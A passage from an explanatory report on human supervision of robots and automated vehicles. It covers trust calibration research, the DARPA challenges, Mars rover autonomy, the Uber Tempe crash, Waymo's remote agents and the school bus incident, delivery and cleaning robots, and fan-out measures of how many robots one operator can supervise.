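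An operator can distrust a robot's alarms and still rely too much on the absence of an alarm. If they have learned from false alarms to dismiss warnings, but the robot's arm has never hit a pipe without a warning, they may ignore the next alarm and also fail to look when there isn't one. A single rating of "trust in the robot" would not describe either attitude, because it would combine the two.

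### What changes people's trust

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 studies for *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, but only 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26. In the experiments, the average difference between conditions was 0.71 standard deviations, which means the typical person in the higher-trust condition trusted the robot more than about 76% of people in the other condition did.

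Characteristics of the robot mattered most, particularly its performance, which had a correlation of 0.34 with trust. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2011 to mid-2020 also found that experiments on the robot's performance were the most likely to raise trust. This is reassuring, since trust should depend on performance. But that correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34² ≈ 0.12), so people who have watched the same robot succeed and fail can still disagree widely about how much to trust it.

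We can't determine from these analyses whether people trust robots too much. A person's trust might rise from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale when a robot improves, but the scale doesn't define a correct rating for a robot that grips 95% of valves.

### Why high trust isn't proof of over-reliance

To look for over-reliance, researchers can sort every proposal into four groups:

| | The robot is right | The robot is wrong |
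|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Over-trust |
| **The operator rejects** | Under-trust | Appropriate rejection |

Measuring whether an operator trusts a robot too much requires checking which proposals they accept, not only how many. Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals, 90 of them right, and two operators each accept 90. The first accepts exactly the right ones. The second accepts 81 right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones, as expected if they picked 90 at random. Both match their reliance to the robot's average reliability, and both might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

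Even where trust and behaviour are closely linked, some people's choices don't match the trust they report. Robinette and colleagues found a correlation of 0.745 between participants saying they trusted the robot and choosing to use it. If half the participants trusted the robot and half used it, about one in eight would have trusted it without using it or used it without trusting it. Participants were asked about their trust only after they had chosen and been through the maze, so some may have described their trust in a way that fitted what they had done.

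Lee and See explain that an operator may trust automation but not use it, because there isn't time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether an operator uses it. Desai and colleagues (2013) saw this difference between trust and use in people who supervised a remote robot and could change how much it did by itself. When the robot displayed its confidence, people changed how they divided the work with it, without a corresponding change in trust. Trust also recovered slowly after a drop in reliability, and a single questionnaire at the end of a run hid the effect of early failures.

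Bodily signals are even harder to interpret. Skin conductance rises with stress and physical effort as well as with distrust, so an index like the one in the swabbing study can't by itself show whether somebody would approve a bad grasp. Surveys of expectations don't show what people would do either. In one that Wagner describes, 55% of parents of children with a mobility disorder expected their child to climb, jump or run while wearing a robotic exoskeleton. That is a useful warning for manufacturers, but the result doesn't show how many parents would let their child try.

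### Letting operators see the robot fail

One way to correct over-trust is to let operators experience failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with help from a fault-diagnosis system. During training, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the system could make mistakes. The researchers then measured checking directly by recording how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

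People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, but many still didn't check everything they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the system later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Experiencing failures reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. The experiment had only 24 participants and one kind of plant, and it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

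For the valve robot, training could include a grasp that looks good on the screen but slips when the wheel starts to turn, and a highlighted valve that isn't the one in the work order. Operators should see failures that are hard to notice, since the maze experiments suggest that people adjust their trust to obvious failures without being taught. The failures also have to occur about as often as they would in real use. A trainee who sees the robot fail every third time may later steer manually to valves that it would have gripped well on its own.

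### Saying how sure the robot is

Another approach is to tell the operator when the robot is less likely to be right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tried this in a flight simulator with pilots who used a decision aid for handling ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its confidence in each diagnosis, updated continuously. Pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

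Better-calibrated trust doesn't always produce better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI model's confidence in its predictions about other people's incomes. The participants relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their decisions with its help were no more accurate. People can correct a model only if they have information it lacks. Robot operators often have such information, for example which valve the work order is for, but they may be no better than the robot at judging whether a rusty rim will hold.

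The confidence figure must also be accurate. If a robot displays 95% confidence in grasps that succeed 70% of the time, the figure will encourage operators to stop checking grasps that need checking.

### Repairing trust after a mistake

An apology can restore some of the trust people have lost in a useful robot, depending on when the robot apologises. In simulated office evacuations, a robot first led people to a room by a roundabout route, then tried to regain their trust before or during an emergency. It might apologise for taking so long, promise to be a better guide, blame a camera problem it had since fixed, or give a reason specific to the emergency, such as "This exit is closer."

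In tests with 319 people, these messages could work if the robot gave them when it was asking people to trust it again, but not immediately after the mistake. In one comparison in Wagner's chart, trust was about 23% for an early message and 70% for a late one. Messages that appeared too briefly for people to think about them didn't help.

Whether this is desirable depends on the robot. The apology didn't make the simulated robot any better at finding exits, so it could also have restored trust in a robot that was about to fail again. "I fixed my camera" is useful if it is true and somebody has tested the repair, but a promise to do better gives an operator nothing to check. After a robot drops a container, a more useful message would state what went wrong, what has changed and how many times the robot has since succeeded at the same job.

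### How much experience is enough?

Operators who use a robot every day can learn its strengths from experience, but rare failures take a long time to show up. If a robot has completed n jobs without a failure, its true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

A robot that closes 20 valves a day without a mistake for three working weeks has closed 300. Its failure rate may be zero, but it could also be 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a mistake, or 150 working days. An operator who becomes confident after three good weeks isn't careless, but the evidence supports much less confidence than it seems to.

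Most experiments on trust in robots last an hour or less, so they can't show how trust develops over a period this long. The 12-day home study described earlier followed one person, who learned which objects the robot confused and changed how he worded his requests. His trust had high specificity, and he developed it by seeing frequent, mostly harmless failures. An operator whose robot fails once in six months can't learn this way.

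Robots that run on AI models make this harder, because past performance may not carry over to a slightly different scene. The model that Zhou and colleagues tested, for example, did well in familiar scenes and badly in less familiar ones. A software update can also change how the robot behaves without changing how it looks. The 300 successful valves are then evidence about the old model, and the new one has no record unless somebody has tested it on the same jobs. Operators need to know about the change and should check the first grasps as closely as they would with a new robot.

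## What has happened with robots in service?

Robots have worked under human supervision in a public competition, on Mars, on city streets and in people's homes. More was at stake in most of these cases than in the experiments described so far, but nobody set them up to answer a research question. The person's job also varied widely:

| Robot | What the person sees | What the person decides | What the person does |
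|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster-response robots, 2015 | Pictures and 3D scans over a poor radio link | Which object to use and where to step | Marks targets, corrects plans, sometimes steers |
| Mars rovers | Pictures from after the last drive | Where to go and what to avoid | Sends a plan and waits for the results |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | The road, from the driver's seat | Whether the car is making a mistake | Brakes or steers if it is |
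| Waymo's taxis, 2026 | A question and the car's camera pictures | The answer, or a path to suggest | Replies without steering |
| A cleaning humanoid, 2026 | The home, from a distance | How to do tasks such as making a bed | Performs the movements for the robot to copy |

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held this competition to encourage work on robots for disasters like the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. After trials in December 2013, 23 teams competed in the finals in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or rough ground, and climb stairs. The operators couldn't see the course directly, and DARPA restricted the radio link once a robot was indoors. One connection stayed on at 9,600 bits per second, and a much faster one dropped out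 for up to 30 seconds at a time.

At 9,600 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte picture takes 83 seconds to arrive, while the six 32-bit numbers of a grasp frame take 0.02 seconds. The slow link therefore favoured operators who gave their robots goals.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of how they worked and what went wrong. Operators marked targets in camera pictures and 3D scans, and in many teams software then worked out the object's exact position and size. If everything went to plan, marking the target was typically all the operator had to do. The robots planned their own walking, but operators could correct it. No team steered its robot all the time, but none of the robots could follow an instruction like "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360deg" by itself.

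Teams differed in how much they steered their robots. Team IHMC, which came second, let a person take over when the robot was stuck or expected trouble, according to The Robot Report. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, which came third, used a similar method. NimbRo, which came fourth, controlled its robot more directly. Nine people handled different tasks, one of them wearing a virtual-reality headset. The robots were so different that we can't tell from the ranking which division of work was best.

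Operators were a major source of failures. The top six teams all had serious operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying caused people to make mistakes. Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, chose not to rush. Its robot never fell, and its first run ended only about 30 seconds before the time limit. The team scored as many points as the teams in fourth, fifth and sixth place, but finished seventh because it took longer.

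WPI-CMU also had software that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when its balance looked wrong. During the drilling task, the robot nearly pushed itself over, but the software froze it and the operator moved it back to a stable position. This happened several times in practice and competition, and stopping gave the operator enough time to prevent a fall. It is some of the best field evidence for having a robot stop first and then ask for help.

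Teams were less prepared for losing contact. WPI-CMU lost at least six minutes at the stairs when the link failed where it should have worked. Tartan Rescue's robot lost contact while driving and crashed the car. The team could have programmed it to stop by itself.

Atkeson and colleagues recommend interfaces that require no typing, show little information and offer few choices, and suggest that the best might be a large green "go" button and an even larger red "stop" button. But operators wanted to switch quickly between several levels of control, from moving single joints to selecting whole tasks. A designer could hide the detailed controls until the routine method fails, but operators would then get little practice with them.

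Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared each team's methods with its results. Teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and could show it from different viewpoints. A later summary from Boston Engineering (2022) also links success to operator technique, training and simulating actions before carrying them out. These are correlations among a small number of teams, and well-prepared teams probably had both better displays and more practice, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two. Practice alone wasn't enough, because operators who had trained for months still made errors.

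### Sending goals to Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there from Earth in real time. Engineers usually send commands once per Martian day. They study the pictures from the end of the last drive, mark waypoints and areas to avoid, check the plan and send it. The rover then drives on its own, and the engineers find out hours later how it went.

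The rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, can choose its own path between waypoints. Its software builds a 3D map from pairs of camera pictures, looks for rocks and steep slopes, and picks a safe route. A separate computer processes the pictures, so the rover can plan its route while moving. It covers up to about 120 m an hour this way, compared with about 20 m for its predecessor Curiosity, which has to keep stopping to process its pictures.

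Verma, Maimone and colleagues reported in Science Robotics in 2023 that this software had evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The older rover Opportunity drove 2.4 km this way in 14 years. Perseverance also once drove 699.9 m without anyone on Earth reviewing its progress. In December 2025, NASA said that Perseverance had driven more than 90% of its nearly 40 km autonomously. These figures measure how much of the driving relied on the software to check the ground ahead, while people still chose where the rover should go and what it should study.

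That month, NASA also let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, choose some of the waypoints. Claude planned drives of 210 m and 246 m from orbital images. Engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them and needed to make only minor changes. One was at a narrow passage, where images from the ground, which the model hadn't received, showed sand ripples more clearly.

Unlike DARPA's operators, the engineers had hours to make that change and a rover that could safely wait. Even a checked plan can fail if the robot doesn't detect that the plan isn't working. In 2005 Opportunity drove into a soft ripple of sand, and its wheels kept turning through the rest of the planned drive while it barely moved. Engineers needed more than five weeks to free it. They later had rovers check for slipping during drives and stop if they were slipping too much.

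### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had a clear view of the road and could brake or steer at any moment. Her job was to watch the car and correct its mistakes.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

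| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, away from the road |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Identifies a collision risk, but holds back its response for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Watching the road |
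| 0.02 s before | Leaves self-driving mode | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | Slows under the operator's braking | Brakes |

The car was going about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected Herzberg. Braking hard at 7 m/s², it would need about 28 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at full speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would therefore have to notice the danger about 2.9 seconds before impact. The software detected Herzberg almost twice that long before impact, but the alert came when the car was less than 4 m from her.

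The car responded late partly because its software discarded Herzberg's earlier movements whenever it changed its classification of her, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. The software also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The one-second delay was meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car didn't warn the operator that it had detected a danger.

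The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

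Uber used to put two people in each test car but removed the second several months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking when the self-driving software was in control. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with this system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

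Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Her phone use clearly breached her duty, but Uber had left one person alone to watch a car that usually needed no help, at night, on a route it drove repeatedly. People in the monitoring experiments described earlier missed failures under much easier conditions.

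### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities without anyone watching each car continuously. In an ambiguous situation, a car's software sends a request to a remote agent. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software decides whether to use the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week.

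US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that month how their remote staff work. According to the replies, the companies give these staff different amounts of control. Specialists for Aurora's driverless trucks can only give information and advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's agents can confirm a driving choice that the vehicle proposes but isn't allowed to make by itself. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

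Waymo told the senator that requests get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves most of them itself before the answer arrives. Specially trained agents can also make a stopped car move off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never done this outside training. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

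At 35 mph, a car travels about 4 m during a 250-millisecond signal delay and 78 m during a five-second wait for an agent's answer. Most of the wait is the person's response time, and neither kind of agent could prevent a sudden collision. Waymo leaves emergency braking and steering to the car.

A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows this division of work. A nine-year-old ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says the Waymo car was going 17 mph, braked and hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

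### When the agent gave the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

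Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally. But the Waymo car had already stopped correctly and moved off only after it received the wrong answer.

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Waymo gives an example in which a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check that suggestion against its own sensors, but it couldn't check the answer about the bus that way, because it had asked a question it couldn't settle by itself. A robot can often catch a bad path but has much more trouble catching a wrong answer to a factual question.

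The car could still have given its earlier evidence some weight. Suppose its software was 90% sure that the bus had active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This is far too high for driving past a school bus. The car could wait or ask a second agent. The calculation assumes that whatever confuses the software doesn't also confuse the agent. If sun glare hides the lights from both, the agent's answer adds even less information.

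Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the mistake. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because the agent was in Michigan, where delays are short, and the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it moved off. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence, though not necessarily a US one if they work abroad. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, which could also be a poor camera view, haste or a misreading of the question. If most answers arrive after the car has already solved the problem, agents may also get used to their answers making little difference.

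Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software, after federal investigators began looking into cars that passed school buses. Austin's school district reported many such incidents. The NTSB has described the remote agent's part in only this incident, so its account doesn't show how often agents contributed to the others.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

In December 2026, news reports said that delivery robots in Seoul travelled 99.2% of their distance without human help. The figure comes from an announcement by Woowa Brothers, which runs the robots for its delivery service Baemin, not from a study. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, and Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, both attribute it to the company. Lee's headline misstates the figure as a share of journeys rather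 than distance.

The share of distance travelled autonomously can differ greatly from the share of journeys completed without human help. On a 2 km trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 m, roughly the width of a five-lane road. If every robot needed help crossing one such road, the company could report 99.2% autonomous travel even though no journey was free of human help. If one robot in ten needed help for 160 m, the figure would be the same, but 90% of journeys would be free of help.

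The company did report that remote interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial rate, but didn't give that initial rate. The robots now drive more than 7,000 km a month by themselves, up from about 56 km when the service began. If the 99.2% applies to the current distance, people are still involved in about 0.8% of it, which is also about 56 km a month.

Remote operators used to watch two or three robots continuously. A monitoring system now assigns them specific tasks when a robot needs help, and each operator can oversee more than 20 robots. This resembles Waymo's method, but Woowa Brothers hasn't specified what operators do in each intervention. Rojas (2026) says in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but Lee's report, which the article cites for the Seoul figures,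 does not include that claim.

The percentage also covers only driving, and a robot that drove the whole way by itself would still need someone at each end of the trip. Customers have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders, the head of the company's robotics laboratory told 전 (2026) in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*. People also load the robots at other companies' sites in Seoul. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, a 2026 field study, describes store staff coming outside to put food into waiting robots.

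### A humanoid cleaner with a remote pilot

Cleaning a home involves much more handling of objects, and people still do much of the work. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents out humanoid robots to clean homes. *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises what happened when a reporter from the magazine booked one. For tasks such as making beds and folding laundry, a remote pilot steers the robot by performing movements that it copies, though a customer may see only a robot doing housework.

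On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A co-founder blamed heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. A robot that depends on continuous steering can therefore fail when the pilot's equipment does. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

The company told the reporter that its robots can vacuum and mop without human help, and that it trains its AI models on data from the cleanings. So far it has completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Leaving floors to the software and beds and laundry to the pilots is plausible, because a missed patch of floor is easy to clean again, while a bed or a pile of laundry is different every time. But two visits are too few to establish how well the pilots or the software work.

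### What the records leave out

Companies choose most of the figures they publish about their robots. All seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo argued that the numbers would help competitors, and May Mobility said they could be misleading because companies measure them differently. Both concerns are reasonable, but without the numbers, nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of requests remote staff answer wrongly or judge how serious the problem is.

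Investigators also find some mistakes more easily than others. In Austin, the school bus had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, but if an agent gives a wrong answer on a quiet street and nothing happens, there may be no outside record. The DARPA accounts may also leave out errors, because teams reported their own voluntarily and may not have known about all of them.

None of these cases has a comparison group that isolates the person's contribution. Waymo's letter reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. That is strong evidence about the safety of the whole service, but it doesn't show what the remote agents add. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare similar cars with and without their help, or at least record what each car would have done if nobody had replied. The Uber crash doesn't show how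 often operators in test cars prevented accidents either, since the NTSB investigates accidents that happen.

The percentages for autonomy aren't comparable, even when they sound alike:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 99.2%, Seoul delivery robots | Distance travelled without human intervention |
| 88%, Perseverance | Distance for which the rover's own software evaluated the ground |
| Over 80%, Serve Robotics | The company's estimate of how much of their environment its delivery robots can navigate autonomously |

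The last figure comes from a company description reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots. Although 20% is 25 times 0.8%, these figures don't show that Serve's robots need 25 times as much help as Seoul's.

Measuring autonomy by distance also gives little weight to the moments when a robot needs a person, because the robot is often standing still or moving slowly at those times. Suppose a delivery robot covers 992 m by itself in 15 minutes, then waits at a busy crossing for five minutes until an operator helps it over the last 8 m. It was autonomous for 99.2% of the distance but only 75% of the time. If the crossing is the only place where a car could hit it, the operator was also responsible for the most dangerous part of the trip.

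## How many robots can one operator supervise?

One person can supervise several robots only if each robot can work unattended for a while, so the number depends on how much the operator delegates. In tests, it has ranged from barely one to about 90. An operator who steers a gripper to a valve has no attention left for a second robot. An operator who taps the valve instead is free while the arm moves, and one who delegates a whole round of inspections is free for much longer.

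### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate the number from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out, is

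fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a valve robot works for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. The fan-out is 9.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 20. While the operator helps one robot, the other 19 work, and after ten minutes the first robot needs help again. If the operator steers the robot instead, neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is about 1.

Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 39. But improving one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, since it takes longer to run into a problem, but it then does less work.

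Olsen and Wood measured this number directly in *Fan-out*. Groups of eight people raced for prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots and directed each one by dragging a marker to its destination. The table gives the average number of robots moving at once.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Many obstacles (35% density) | Fewer obstacles (22% density) |
|---|---|---|
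| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

With the planning robots, fewer obstacles nearly doubled the fan-out, although the robots and the screen were the same. Fan-out measured in a tidy plant is therefore a poor predictor of fan-out in a cluttered one. These simulated robots also never crashed, so people could leave them alone more safely than real ones.

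Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without users, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they set nearer goals when they didn't trust it to get around obstacles. Distrust can therefore reduce fan-out even when the robot would have got around the obstacles by itself.

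A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, the average number in motion fell from 4.4 to 1.6. But together they covered about 80% more distance per second, calculated as the number of moving robots times their speed.

### When two robots need help at once

Twenty robots that each need 30 seconds of help every ten minutes take up all of the operator's time. The operator can keep up only if the robots need help one after another, at regular intervals.

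Suppose robot 7 loses its grip on a valve just as an obstacle blocks robot 12's path. The operator spends 30 seconds helping robot 7 and then 30 seconds helping robot 12, so robot 12 is stopped for a minute. If the operator also needs 15 seconds to work out where robot 12 is and what it was doing, it is stopped for 75 seconds.

With 20 robots, requests for help constantly overlap. If working and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory), a robot waits about 93 seconds on average for its 30 seconds of help. With ten robots, the average wait is about 21 seconds. Waymo's pool of remote agents shortens such queues because any free agent can answer, but that agent may never have seen the scene before.

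Operators spend much of their interaction time getting to know the scene. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They think the need to understand each new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Tapping a target mainly shortens the last step. It doesn't help the operator work out why a robot has stopped, so a clear message and a few seconds of recorded video might save more time than a faster way to give commands.

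Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a robot waits an average of 30 seconds each time it needs help, the estimate for the valve robots falls from 20 to 9.5 / 1 + 1 = 10.5, so one operator could supervise ten. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit would be 14 robots, which together need seven minutes of attention in every ten.

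They then measured the delays with 12 people, most of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

| Why the drone was waiting | Average delay |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 81.5 s |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 s |
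| The operator hadn't noticed the problem | 263.7 s |

Unnoticed problems caused by far the longest delays, even with only four drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that, in total, waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on what help the software gave. The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

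In another version, the software showed upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. The students who lined up boxes in advance in Kaber and Endsley's game seem to have had the same trouble. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

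The revised formula may underestimate how many robots one operator can supervise, because it counts queuing time twice. While robot 12 waits, the operator is busy with robot 7, and the formula has already counted that time as interaction. Delays from unnoticed problems aren't counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded them only when the operator wasn't doing anything else. These delays made up most of the waiting, so much of the reduction would probably remain in a more exact model. A robot that stops and calls for help can shorten them, but only for problems it detects.

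### Two humanoids and one headset

NASA engineers have shown one operator controlling two real humanoid robots through a virtual-reality headset. Jorgensen, Wonsick and colleagues designed the interface for bomb disposal and describe it in *Cockpit Interface for Locomotion and Manipulation Control of the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid*. They note that with earlier mouse-and-keyboard interfaces, a robot could spend up to half its time waiting for commands.

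The operator can mark a place for the robot to walk to, then inspect and approve the planned footsteps. For arm work, the robot copies the operator's movements. Saying "thaw left arm" makes the robot's left arm follow the operator's, and "freeze left arm" stops it.

In the demonstration, the first robot looked under a car with a camera on a pole and found a mock bomb. The operator pressed a button to switch to the second robot, which fetched a device to set off the bomb and walked it to the car. The operator then placed the device using the picture from the first robot's camera.

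One robot held the camera to provide a better view while the other placed the device, so the demonstration doesn't show that one person can do two delicate jobs at once. Jorgensen and colleagues didn't measure the operator's workload or compare the interface with one operator per robot, and they say studies with bomb-disposal personnel are still needed.

### One supervisor underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots explored underground courses, mapped them and reported the objects they found. Once the robots entered, only one person per team could communicate with them. DARPA intended this rule to limit human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). Before the final, the winning team rebuilt its interface so the supervisor could control every robot and collect the maps and reports on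 one computer.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes another team's 60-minute final, in which one supervisor oversaw four robots. The supervisor steered only to launch each robot and on five later occasions, at least once to get a robot through fog. The robots worked for at most 240 robot-minutes in total, so after launch the supervisor intervened at least once per 48 minutes of robot work on average. These interventions were rare, but the team would have done much worse without them.

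Steering also took up only a small part of the supervisor's hour. The rest went to watching video, reviewing the robots' reports of objects and passing them on to DARPA. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) found a similar division of work in practice runs in a cave, where the operator did little to direct the robots but had to filter out false detections. An estimate of fan-out that counts only the time spent getting robots moving again would leave out most of this work.

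*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that one team's supervisor had a substantially higher workload as the fleet grew, and that seemingly small improvements to the interface then reduced it drastically. The supervisor could also mark a place that looked interesting and send a robot to inspect it. The supervisor used this command, which is close to tap-to-act, to occasionally correct robots that otherwise chose their own routes.

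### A swarm of nearly 100 vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger groups of small drones and wheeled robots, which explored mock towns at US military training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At the last exercise, in November 2021, one commander at a time directed roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles on the main days, along with 30 or more simulated ones.

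The commander wore a headset that showed a 3D model of the town. They could select a building and choose "Surveil", and software would pick and send suitable vehicles to inspect it. One command late in the visitors' demonstration was meant to assign nearly 60 vehicles. The simple fan-out formula doesn't fit this kind of control because the operator directs a group rather than each robot in turn.

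Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the threshold for overload. On the day of the visitors' demonstration, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, the share was 16% in the first 35 minutes. Vehicles blocked each other near the launch area, and the commander had to send new commands to free them.

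The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left. The commander was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemies had disabled, and how many needed new batteries. Monitoring the swarm could apparently be as demanding as directing it.

These workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from a model of a different task. Stress also raises heart rate, and the commander rated their stress at six out of seven when the demonstration began. More importantly, the study measured the commander's workload but didn't measure how long problems went unnoticed, which caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

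The result also depended on unusually experienced operators and a lot of help from teammates. Both commanders had helped develop the system and practised with it for years. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. The vehicles cost only about $750 to $3,900 each, and the team could lose many of them and still continue the mission. The fact that one person commanded 90 such vehicles doesn't imply that one person could oversee 90 robot arms turning valves in a chemical plant.

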